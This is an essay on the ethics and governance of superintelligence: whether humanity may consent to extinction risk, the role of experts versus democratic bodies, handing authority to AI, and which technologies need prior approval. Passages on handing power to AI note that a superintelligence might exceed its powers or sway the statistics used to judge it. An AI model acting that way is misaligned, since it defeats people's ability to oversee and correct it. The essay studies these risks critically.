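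Whether any objection remains depends on what is bad about human extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards, when there are no people. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

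What Torres calls equivalence views hold that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible one because it would have the highest possible death toll, but that the absence of people afterwards would harm nobody. Torres holds this view. Further-loss views count the absence of people as a loss in addition to the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed.

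People in all three camps can oppose the referendum because it might lead to the deaths of billions who had not agreed. According to Torres, even most pro-extinctionists accept that suffering and involuntary early death are bad, and many explicitly reject any method of extinction that would violate people's rights.

They disagree about the unanimous gamble. Someone with an equivalence view could still regret the deaths if it went wrong, since a climber who accepts the risk of an avalanche does not want to die in one. But it is hard to see whom the climbers would have wronged. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns comes to a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In a passage that Torres quotes, she argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it did no involuntary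 harm to the interests of people alive now, and that the extinction would then not be wrong. The unanimous gamble seems to pass her test, but the referendum fails it because some people voted no and children could not vote.

### People who will never exist

An obvious objection is that the eight billion people alive today would be accepting the risk without asking their descendants. If superintelligence left the world poorer or less free, people born into it could say that their ancestors had treated them badly, but if it caused extinction, there would be no descendants to make that complaint.

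The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in Tiarsmith's *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (2013), held that future people have rights because of the interests they will have once they exist, but he did not think they have an interest in coming into existence. Tiarsmith finds an awkward result in theories of this kind, including John Rawls's. Under these theories, a generation that leaves its successors a ruined world fails in its duty to them, but it could escape the duty by ruining the world so thoroughly that it had no successors.

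Some philosophers accept the result. Jan Narveson denies that we have any duty to keep humanity going, and sees nothing bad in people freely choosing not to have children, even if the species dies out. Tiarsmith replies that nobody can consider a moral principle binding and not care whether anyone will be left to follow it. This does not seem to follow, because a principle can bind people without requiring that there always be people to follow it, just as the rules of chess forbid cheating without requiring anyone to keep playing.

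Even hypothetical consent from future people would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. As Barnett notes in the exchange with Greenblatt, children do not consent to their own existence, so parents have to judge whether a child's life will be good. In Andrae's fictitious vote of all future generations, the list of voters would depend on the result, as it did when Goodin's county had to choose which valley to flood. The list might eventually include trillions of people if humanity survives, but would end with the people alive today if it dies out.

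Even a successful gamble might leave many people unborn. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas (1972) argued that if people stopped dying they would also have to stop having children, and asked what right the old would have to take the place of the young. He thought a world without children would lose the curiosity of people seeing everything for the first time. Settling other planets might make room for children, but otherwise voters who won the long lives Bostrom describes would spend them in a world with very few newcomers. Jonas remarked that the unborn have "no lobby", and nobody can vote on their behalf.

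### Hans Jonas on staking humanity

Jonas, a German-born philosopher who died in 1993, tried to explain, without relying on anyone's complaint, why we must not risk humanity's existence. He held that responsibility for future generations must be "independent of any idea of a right" (quoted in Philosophy World Democracy), and so of any exchange between them and us. His model was the care parents owe a newborn, who can do nothing for them in return.

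In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas concluded that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity should ever "be made a stake in the hazards of action". A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books presents this as a reply to people who think we must improve the human condition whatever the consequences, and calls their attitude unduly pessimistic about life as it is. Jonas would surely have disliked Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a patient with a failing heart.

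Jonas thought that an individual's right to end her own life is open to argument, and that she may do so in some circumstances, but that humanity as a whole never has that right. On this view, the ten climbers may set off, but eight billion people may not jointly accept a risk of extinction, even though each of them could have taken the same risk of death alone.

Human extinction differs from the climbers' deaths because no other people would remain. Jonas thought that the world must contain beings who can take responsibility, because without them there would be no moral obligations. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) explains that he thought we owe this to the "idea of Man", which requires human beings to embody it, rather than to particular future people. This avoids the puzzle about people who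 never exist, because the duty does not depend on any of them having a claim.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, drew a similar contrast. He saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, but Torres quotes him as calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Sidgwick thought it a crime because of the happiness that would be lost, whereas Jonas thought humanity should continue even if there was more misery than happiness.

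Bare survival would not have satisfied Jonas either. Suppose a superintelligence kept everyone alive as contented pets who never had to make a decision. Their descendants might not mind, because they would have known nothing else. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought that in such a case "the absence of protest" would itself be the gravest accusation against the people responsible. His rule therefore applies to the peaceful loss of self-government that worries Lazar and Pascal, as well as to extinction.

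The rule's weakness is its foundation. Jonas conceded that the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction, so Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction does not rule it out. He thought only metaphysics could supply the missing reason, and admitted in 1972 that he got "stuck" there. Tiarsmith agrees that humanity must continue, but judges Jonas's later argument for this untenable and tries to repair it. If everyone alive had already agreed to the gamble, a duty to an idea would be unlikely to change anyone's mind.

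### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

The philosopher Johann Frick offers a less metaphysical reason to refuse. He argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that valuing something in this way usually includes wanting it to last. People try to save endangered languages and animal species without working out who would be worse off if they vanished. Frick does not conclude that we should create as many happy people as possible, just as someone who loves a language doesn't have to want as many speakers as possible.

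Unanimity does not remove this objection. The fellows of a college founded 500 years ago might all vote to close it and share out the money. They would not wrong one another, but they would destroy something worth keeping that was never simply theirs. Frick's argument gives the voters a reason against the gamble but does not absolutely forbid it. The fellows could reasonably put the college at some risk for a good enough purpose, such as sheltering refugees in a war.

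Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, asks people to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that a collision will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most of us would then lose interest in much of what we now care about, because our interest depends more than we realise on people coming after us. For example, a scientist might see little point in starting research that would take fifty years to produce a cancer treatment.

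Scheffler's thought experiment helps to explain why so many people find extinction horrifying. It is a weaker objection to a risk approved by unanimous vote, because living people can consider the loss of meaning in their own lives when they vote. If they have done so and still approve the risk, their decision already takes the objection into account.

Some further-loss views put far more weight on the future. Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought that killing the final 1 percent would make a much greater difference than killing the other 99, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Torres cites estimates that the universe could one day hold at least 10^58 people, most of them living in computer simulations. If all those lives count, the wishes of eight billion voters hardly matter. Some people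 who take such numbers seriously may still want superintelligence eventually, since it might make such a future possible, but they have a strong reason to delay building it for as long as delay makes it safer.

James Lenman doubts that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, whether humanity ends sooner or later. It will end eventually anyway, and a longer series of generations is not obviously better than a shorter one, just as a symphony is not better merely for being longer. Lenman agrees that extinction could be terrible for the last people, which gives us good reason to care about it. But if approval is unanimous, the people who might be the last have accepted the risk.

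His opponents can reply that stopping an orchestra halfway through the second movement ruins the piece. Torres calls a version of this reply the unfinished business argument. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would cut off projects that take many generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. The example is awkward for opponents of superintelligence, because superintelligence might complete the theory much sooner. Scott Aaronson was willing to accept a 2 percent risk for roughly that reason.

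Other minds might also carry on after us. Barnett argues that the outcome matters for AI systems too. He predicts that they will live peacefully alongside humans, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if they turned violent. If he is right about what they will be like, thought and purpose would survive human extinction, and machines might even take on the responsibility that Jonas cared about. But voters could not be sure that the systems replacing them would experience anything.

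The objections that would remain even if everyone approved the risk are more disputed than the objections to letting a majority impose it. A person can have no opinion about the value of 10^58 simulated lives and still be sure that her neighbours may not risk her life, or her child's, when she has refused. Since no real vote would be unanimous, AI companies would still face the less disputed objections.

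### When the risk is very small

Suppose instead that 70 percent of adults vote yes and that researchers have reduced the risk of extinction from 10 percent to one in a billion. In a population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, about as many as die on the world's roads in under four minutes. The people who voted no would have little reason to object on their own behalf, since their neighbours' cars endanger them far more. Parents accept much greater risks for their children when they drive them to school.

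Guggenberger and Offe might not have been satisfied. They thought that taking for granted that your region would stay habitable was fundamentally different from living with a one-in-ten-million risk that somebody had knowingly accepted. They wrote that people experience such a risk as an intrusion, or even as an expulsion. The feeling is understandable, especially where nobody has shown that the project is needed. But if such a small risk could invalidate a majority's decision, governments could hardly build anything large.

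Future lives make a bigger difference to the calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent considers how small a risk of destroying the planet would have to be to be acceptable if we counted the people who would never be born. If 100 million people were born every year for the next billion years, extinction now would prevent 10^17 lives. Even a one-in-a-billion risk would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, without counting anyone who might live on other planets.

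Kent does not claim to know whether most people would count future lives in this way, but suggests that policy should be based on the majority view. The living would then decide by vote how much the unborn matter, although the living have an obvious interest in the answer.

Taken literally, Jonas's rule makes no exception for tiny risks. But turning down superintelligence also carries some risk of extinction, because it might have helped us deflect an asteroid or stop an engineered plague. A rule against every conceivable risk would therefore forbid both building superintelligence and turning it down. Jonas's rule makes more sense as a ban on knowingly gambling with humanity's existence when the danger is more than a remote possibility.

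The table shows what becomes of each objection when one feature of the original referendum changes.

| Objection to the referendum | Everyone alive agrees, but the risk is still 10 percent | 70 percent agree, but the risk is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| A majority cannot waive a minority's right to life | Disappears, because there is no minority | Very weak, because everyday life imposes larger risks |
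| Children cannot vote | Disappears, but only in a world without children | Very weak, because parents accept larger risks for them |
| The losers can never win a later vote | Disappears, because nobody has lost | Weak, unless knowingly accepting a tiny risk is itself a serious intrusion |
| Future people have not agreed | Survives if it can be wrong to prevent people from existing | Survives if each of a vast number of future lives counts fully |
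| Nobody may stake humanity's existence (Jonas) | Survives | Survives only if the rule covers remote possibilities |
| Humanity is valuable in itself (Frick) | Survives as a reason to refuse, not as a ban | Weak, because large benefits could outweigh it |
| Our lives need others to come after us (Scheffler) | Mostly disappears, because the voters can take it into account | Very weak |

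## If voters may be wrong, who else could rightly decide?

Voters could wrongly approve a gamble with everyone's lives, or refuse a technology that would have saved millions. If a small group of wiser people would avoid both mistakes, it might seem better to let them decide.

The philosophers Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that existential risk gives us a reason to doubt that justice requires democracy. They start from John Rawls's thought experiment about people who must agree on the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote each and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons think they would have a reason to hesitate:

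1. The people choosing do not know which generation they belong to, so they must pick rules that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. No generation would want its ancestors to have followed rules that made extinction more likely, so reducing existential risk would be one of their greatest concerns.
3. Voters are often ignorant, irrational and short-sighted, so it is doubtful that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible.
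4. Some other system that protects people's freedoms might do better, and nobody yet knows which.
5. So the people choosing have some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

Step 3 can hold even if voters are intelligent. One vote almost never decides an election, so a busy nurse gains very little by spending her evenings studying AI policy. She also has little reason to think fairly about politics if she would lose friends by changing her mind. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters will notice soon, and can leave the burdens to people who are not yet born. Most existential risks are distant, unlikely and technical, which makes them especially easy to neglect.

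For step 4, Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a colt with three legs in casts. A man who has a few minutes to bet on several horse races sees the colt hobble past. The other horses might be in even worse condition, but he has good reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. Porter and Gibbons would let societies try some alternatives to democracy, such as epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed people, and lottocracy, in which lawmakers are ordinary people chosen by lot. Any such system would have to keep freedom of conscience and equality of opportunity, and any political inequality would have to benefit the people with less power.

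Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know which system would keep existential risk lowest, and they allow that it might be democracy. They also accept that other considerations might outweigh theirs, such as the self-respect that people get from having an equal vote.

The argument fits AI less well than it fits asteroids. Voters may well ignore a collision that is a million years away, but AI companies expect superintelligence soon, and most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. The public seems more cautious about AI than the people who would decide instead. Experimenting with new kinds of government would also take decades. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not justify leaving the decision to AI companies, which face short-term pressures of their own, including from investors.

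### Whose values would the experts use?

People who study existential risk for a living know far more about it than most voters. But Cremer and Kemp, who worked in the field at Oxford and Cambridge, warn in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that its most influential approach depends on values few people share. Its supporters want humans to develop into longer-lived and happier "posthuman" beings. They also want as much total wellbeing in the universe as possible, and think the far future should often take priority over the present. In a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes this view of wellbeing. Another survey, of a transhumanist association in 2007, found that 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men.

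These values affect what counts as a disaster. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. If the public decided never to build superintelligence, a committee of experts using this definition might conclude that the public had caused the kind of disaster the committee was appointed to prevent.

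Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to rely on only one unusual view when nobody is sure which view is right, though they do not say that an unusual view must be false. They also think experts who dismiss the public's moral intuitions need strong arguments for doing so. Their example of a fair world with old-fashioned technology does not count directly against Porter and Gibbons, who define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of people's ability to act justly and pursue their own idea of a good life. Such a world would not be a catastrophe by that definition. But someone would still have to choose between the two definitions, and expertise in computing would be little help in making that choice.

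The American political scientist Robert Dahl made a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He used the term guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, for rule by people who supposedly know best. He worried that a small circle of officials and strategists had become guardians in practice, because hardly anyone else could follow the subject. They knew a lot about missiles, but whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war is a moral question, and a missile engineer is no better qualified to answer it than anyone else. Guardians would also have to be good people, and stay good once they had power. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises Dahl as arguing that these demands were practically impossible to meet and that no identifiable group had ever met them.

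An AI researcher may be able to estimate the chance that a new system will escape human control. Whether a 2 percent chance of extinction is worth taking for longer lives is a different kind of question, and well-informed people give very different answers to it. Dahl's argument still leaves experts a large role, because a public that ignored their estimates would be deciding without knowing the risks, like a patient who refuses to hear how often an operation fails.

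### Can a crowd be wiser than the experts?

Hélène Landemore, who wants a world citizens' assembly on AI, argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and varied groups can make better decisions than a few experts. She relies partly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has a 55 percent chance of choosing correctly. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 percent.

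The theorem applies equally when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 16 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 less than 0.1 percent of the time. Porter and Gibbons think that voters probably fall below 50 percent on many important questions, including existential risk. They add that voters do not decide independently, and that the right answer is often not on the ballot. Nobody can measure how good voters' judgement about superintelligence is, so we cannot use the theorem to decide whether to trust them.

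Landemore relies more on the variety of people in a group. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury is about to convict a boy of stabbing his father. A juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and an elderly juror notices marks on a witness's nose that suggest she normally wears glasses. Neither man is an expert, but each contributes something the lawyers missed.

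Porter and Gibbons reply that variety helps only if a group's members are competent enough, and that a group might do better if it screened out its most ignorant members. This may be true, but it depends on the screening. An exam in criminal law would probably have kept the man from the slum off the jury. Similarly, an exam in computer science would admit many people who work for AI companies and exclude most of the people who might lose their jobs to AI.

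Today's democracies are also richer and less prone to famine than today's dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons accept this, but suggest that the cause may be free institutions such as independent courts, rather than elections. They also point out that the better system might be one nobody has tried. That is hard to disprove, but it would be strange to trust an untried system of government with a decision that could kill everyone.

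### Being right does not make someone the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that even if experts knew best, in morality as well as in engineering, this would not entitle them to rule. He called the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy, and imagined answering the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician who knows exactly what her neighbour should eat can advise him, but her knowledge doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

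Estlund thought that knowledge mattered, and that a procedure should do better than chance. Tossing a coin would give every voter's opinion equal weight, but nobody would want to settle a question about extinction that way. He also thought that people must be able to accept the procedure from any reasonable point of view. Rule by the wise fails this condition, because reasonable people disagree about who the wise are.

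His objection is to ruling people, which is different from stopping them from doing wrong. A passenger who takes a drunk driver's keys does not gain the right to decide where the car goes. Similarly, if a majority voted for a gamble that would violate other people's right to life, a court that blocked it would be protecting the minority without claiming to govern the country. Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls himself thought a just constitution could let judges overrule a majority in this way.

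Hans Jonas held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, and he considered the possibility that a benevolent tyrant might have to suspend democratic institutions to avert a catastrophe. His main worry was the ruin of the environment, and he doubted that voters would accept hardship for the sake of people not yet born. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020) shares his doubts about settling such conflicts between generations by majority vote, but objects that centralised power has legitimacy problems of its own. It proposes using a more modest ethics of prudence to judge when a society might occasionally set majority rule aside without exposing itself to arbitrary domination.

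A tyrant would also be a poor choice to enforce Jonas's own rule against gambling with humanity. His subjects would have only his word that he was benevolent, and nobody could stop him if he decided to gamble. Enforcing the rule requires only a veto, which a constitutional court could hold while elected politicians decided everything else.

### A hundred citizens with months to study

If voters' main failing is ignorance, giving some of them time to learn might be better than replacing them. Porter and Gibbons consider several reforms to democracy, such as giving younger people's votes more weight and appointing officials to defend future generations. They suspect that chambers chosen by lot would do the most to reduce ignorance and irrationality, because members would hear from experts and discuss the evidence at length. But they think a chamber with stricter entry requirements might do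 better.

Ryan Greenblatt described a small chamber of this kind, in which a hundred randomly chosen English speakers would study AI for several months. They would weigh risk against speed and decide whether speeding up AI worldwide was a good idea at all. When Greenblatt put the case to Barnett on 22 June 2025, he predicted that Barnett would disregard the group's conclusion, because Barnett prefers to judge what people want from the choices they make in their own lives. Greenblatt did not predict what the group would conclude.

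In his reply, Barnett explained why he thought the group would roughly keep the present pace of development. He expected ordinary citizens to defer to the policymakers and academics who had studied the subject, most of whom then favoured roughly that pace. He also expected any new rules to deal mostly with familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children, and a sizeable minority to insist on staying ahead of China.

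He gave two reasons for not deferring to the group himself. One was that a few months is too short. We trust people with doctorates to design vaccine policy, he wrote, and would not hand it over to people who had spent a few months reading about vaccines online. The other was that the group would be considering what is good for the world. People think differently about that and about what they want for themselves, and he cares more about what they want for themselves.

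The vaccine comparison is only partly right. Immunologists should judge whether a vaccine works, but the public should also help decide whether the law should force parents to vaccinate their children. Barnett's two predictions are also in some tension, because citizens' lack of expertise matters much less if they would mostly defer to experts.

His point about personal wishes is better. A man who would take a risky drug himself might vote against it on a committee because he feels responsible for other people. But AI development would put other people at risk, so it seems right for citizens to think about more than their own lives. The man's private choices could show that he would take the drug, but not that he thinks his neighbours should have to.

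The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research let the work continue with extra precautions, which is much the kind of conclusion Barnett predicts. But his forecast depended on what experts thought in June 2025. The four largest AI laboratories have since endorsed a slower pace, so a group that deferred to experts today might well be more cautious.

### Giving up the decision for good

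A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl doubted human rulers could have. Rost, who directs an institute that studies how to govern superintelligence, points out that the case against guardianship could then no longer rest on those doubts. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios journalist Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

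Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, although not all of them welcome it.

Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as rejecting any trade of "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions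 faster, a view close to Estlund's.

Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern a society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In February he had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. The distinction could reconcile them, since letting a car brake by itself does not let it govern anyone. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" as slogans while building much the same products. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026), Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed.

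However, a system given enough tasks can end up governing, which is what Lazar and Pascal fear. Rost describes how legislatures impressed by a system's work in one field might keep voting lawfully to give it others, until they had little left to decide. An emergency could speed this up, because people would probably forgive a system that exceeded its powers and saved many lives.

To find out whether limits could prevent this, Rost analyses an arrangement that is as favourable as possible. The superintelligence tries to do its job, which the constitution restricts to a field such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions may overrule or dismiss it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost then applies six tests drawn mostly from political theory, and finds that the arrangement fails four of them for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove:

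- Citizens could not judge the reasons for its decisions, because they could not follow its thinking even if they could see all of it.
- It could interfere in people's lives as it pleased, whether or not it ever did.
- Its field would tend to grow.
- Everything would depend on a single system, so a failure could be catastrophic.

The other two tests are whether people could hold the system to account and whether they could correct it or shut it down. Rost thinks these depend more on technical progress.

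A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but politicians can compare inflation with the target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, another may still work. With a superintelligence, every check depends on whether people can tell how well it is doing, so all of them could fail together. The Romans gave Cincinnatus the powers of a dictator in 458 BC, and he dealt with the crisis and resigned within sixteen days. He was an admirable man, but other Romans could also have punished him for keeping power.

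One could object that an unelected machine is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost answers that not all unelected human bodies fail them, and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. A better objection is that people often rely on things they cannot follow. A computer can check every line of a mathematical proof too long for anyone to read, though no computer can check whether a war is worth fighting. Citizens could try to judge a superintelligence by its results, as they judge a doctor whose explanations they don't understand. Rost replies that the superintelligence might be able to influence the statistics they used to judge it.

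After a permanent handover, voters would not even have the right to dismiss the system. John Stuart Mill considered a similar choice in *On Liberty* (1859) when he asked whether a man may sell himself into slavery. Mill thought that respect for liberty should normally lead the law to let people make their own mistakes. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices at once, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free. Mill therefore concluded that the principle of freedom does not entitle anyone to be "free not to be free".

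People make other irreversible choices. A woman who gives her brother a kidney can't have it back, but she can still decide how to spend the rest of her life. Mill's argument applies only to giving up that wider freedom, so it doesn't rule out letting AI run a country's power grid, but it counts against handing over government permanently. Handing over government would also be worse than what Mill's slave does, because he sells only himself, while the country would bind people who voted no and children who had no vote. Germany's constitution already forbids any majority, however large, to abolish democracy.

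A defender of the handover could say that slavery is the wrong comparison, because a kind superintelligence would let people live much as they liked. But Mill also rejected the popular idea that a good despot would be the best ruler. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that such a despot would need "superhuman mental activity" to manage everything well, and that the subjects would become a "mentally passive people", because nobody thinks hard about decisions that are not theirs to make. Mill may have been too pessimistic, since people with no say in government could still run clubs, write books and argue about philosophy.

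Voters who handed over decisions would get out of practice at governing, which could make a temporary handover permanent. If a country let an AI system direct its air traffic for thirty years and trained no human controllers, a vote to take the job back would achieve nothing, because nobody would know how to do it. To keep the choice open, the country would have to keep training controllers and letting them direct real aircraft, even though the machine did the job better.

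## Which technologies should need permission first?

Most inventions are never reviewed by voters, experts or courts, and few people think they should be. Someone who designs a better bicycle pump can sell it tomorrow, but an aircraft maker has to wait years for approval of a new passenger plane. Democracies already sort technologies into those that need permission first and those that don't. AI includes both photo apps and attempts at superintelligence, so it would be odd if every kind of AI belonged in the same group.

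### The case for letting people try things

Permissionless innovation is the policy of letting people build and sell new technology without prior approval and dealing with harms as they appear. Its best-known defender is Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He thinks that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default", and that anyone who wants to stop one should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

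His main argument is that people learn what is safe by trial and error. He follows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who complained in the 1980s that cautious regulators wanted trials without errors. If inventors may try only what they have already proved harmless, nobody makes the small mistakes that would have shown how to make inventions safer. Inventors also can't always predict how an invention will be used. The people who developed the web in the early 1990s could hardly have listed video calls and dating apps in a request for permission.

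Thierer also thinks regulators overlook the benefits they prevent, and warns that a country that bases its policies on worst cases will miss many of the best outcomes. An official has little to lose by delaying a medicine that would have saved five thousand people, because their families will probably never know, whereas newspapers will print the photographs of fifty people killed by a medicine she approved.

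Requiring permission also tends to protect those who already have it. New York City capped the number of taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a single licence sold for more than $1 million. Thierer worries that established companies gain influence over their regulators and use it to keep newcomers out, which economists call regulatory capture. A $10 million AI licence would barely inconvenience OpenAI but could bankrupt a rival with ten employees.

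### Harms too large to learn from

Thierer makes an exception for harm that is very likely, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He does not think AI in general meets that description. In his 2023 R Street Institute report, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he wanted countries and developers to keep discussing the dangers, and thought treaties could help against some malicious uses. But he considered a global AI regulator unwise, much as Dean Ball did later. He also thought pauses were futile because many countries would never give up an ability their adversaries were developing.

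Most of that is an argument that a ban would fail. Whether superintelligence should be banned if a ban could work depends on Thierer's list of conditions. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that it is very likely. Requiring a high likelihood seems too strict for the largest harms. If a dam had a one-in-ten chance of bursting this winter, any sensible council would move the people who live below it, even though the dam would probably hold.

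The legal scholar Cass Sunstein requires less certainty. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he attacked the broad precautionary principle, which would forbid any activity until someone has shown it to be safe. He objected that precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal, and the smoke will kill people. The same objection applies to Jonas's rule if we take it literally.

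Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided the precaution does not sacrifice too much. The worst outcome of building superintelligence soon is extinction, while the worst outcome of waiting a few years is probably that many millions of people die of diseases it could have cured. By this comparison waiting is better, although Matthew Barnett would say that those deaths are far too great a sacrifice. Sunstein also thinks it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open, as a house buyer might pay a deposit while waiting for a survey. Delaying superintelligence keeps the choice open because people can still build it later.

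His principle applies when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, which is exactly when Thierer's exception does not. But somebody still has to decide which catastrophes are credible enough to count, or people could block a harmless technology just by imagining a catastrophe it might cause.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Physicists in the early 1930s did not know that this was impossible. Luckily, bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

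Trial and error can't protect anyone from what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, because people can't uninvent it. He thinks civilisation could survive one only if it became much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments. He considers constant surveillance of everyone as a possible solution, but recognises that a tyrant could easily abuse it.

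Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis does not by itself justify licensing any particular technology, because any technology that has not yet been invented could turn out to devastate civilisation. A licensing office needs evidence about the specific technology it is considering. AI is unusual because some of the people building it say it could be that destructive. It could also make other technologies more dangerous. If an amateur could make a pandemic virus with a model's help, a weapon that now takes a skilled team would become more like the nuclear bomb Bostrom imagines, which people could make from glass, metal and a battery.

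### Five tests

Even if Thierer and Sunstein disagreed about AI, they could both ask how bad a new technology's worst credible outcome is, whether people could undo it, whether it would harm outsiders, and whether smaller harms would give warning first. The answers help settle who should bear the burden of proof. Critics should have to show that a product does harm if its mistakes would be small and reversible, but its makers should have to show that it is safe if one mistake could kill millions of strangers without warning.

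Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, explains why it matters whether outsiders bear the risk. Suppose your neighbour is choking inside your house. A passer-by may kick down your front door to save her. Blowing the door open with explosives might be easier, but it carries a small chance of burning down the house. The expected damage could be the same for both methods, yet you could reasonably mind the second much more. Because reasonable people differ about such risks, Jonker thinks those who would suffer the bad outcomes should take part in the decision. Where they can't, whoever decides should be especially cautious about losses to the most vulnerable, partly because decision-makers often have reasons to take more risk than the people affected would. Jonker is writing about businesses and development agencies in poor countries, but AI companies have the same incentive.

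The table applies the tests to four kinds of AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

| Test | Photo app | AI that reads medical scans | Frontier model | Attempt at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible case | Humiliating fake pictures | Missed cancers in many patients | A pandemic or crippling cyberattack | Human extinction |
| Can people undo it? | Partly | Not for those patients, but hospitals can stop using it | Only while someone can still withdraw the model | No |
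| Do outsiders bear the risk? | Sometimes | Rarely, but patients do | Yes | Yes, everyone |
| Would smaller harms give warning? | Yes | Yes, if hospitals keep good records | Perhaps | Perhaps not |
| Who should prove what? | Critics, that it does harm | The maker, that it works for its stated purpose | The developer, that its safeguards hold | The developer, before starting, that people will stay in control |

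The fact that a technology can harm people who don't use it is not enough to justify requiring prior approval. A man can use a photo app to put his colleague's face on a naked body without her consent. But a legislature can outlaw making such pictures, along with apps designed for the purpose, without having officials inspect every new filter.

Medical AI already needs permission in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, and most of their makers only had to show that the device was about as safe and effective as one already on sale. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and updates within that plan don't need a new decision. This is a practical way to deal with the fact that consent to one model does not cover its successor, but it works only because everyone knows what the device is supposed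 to do.

Frontier models are the hardest case because whether they should need permission first depends on how a company releases them. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), people will copy them and nobody can recall every copy. Releasing the weights should therefore require stronger proof of safety than offering the same model through a website.

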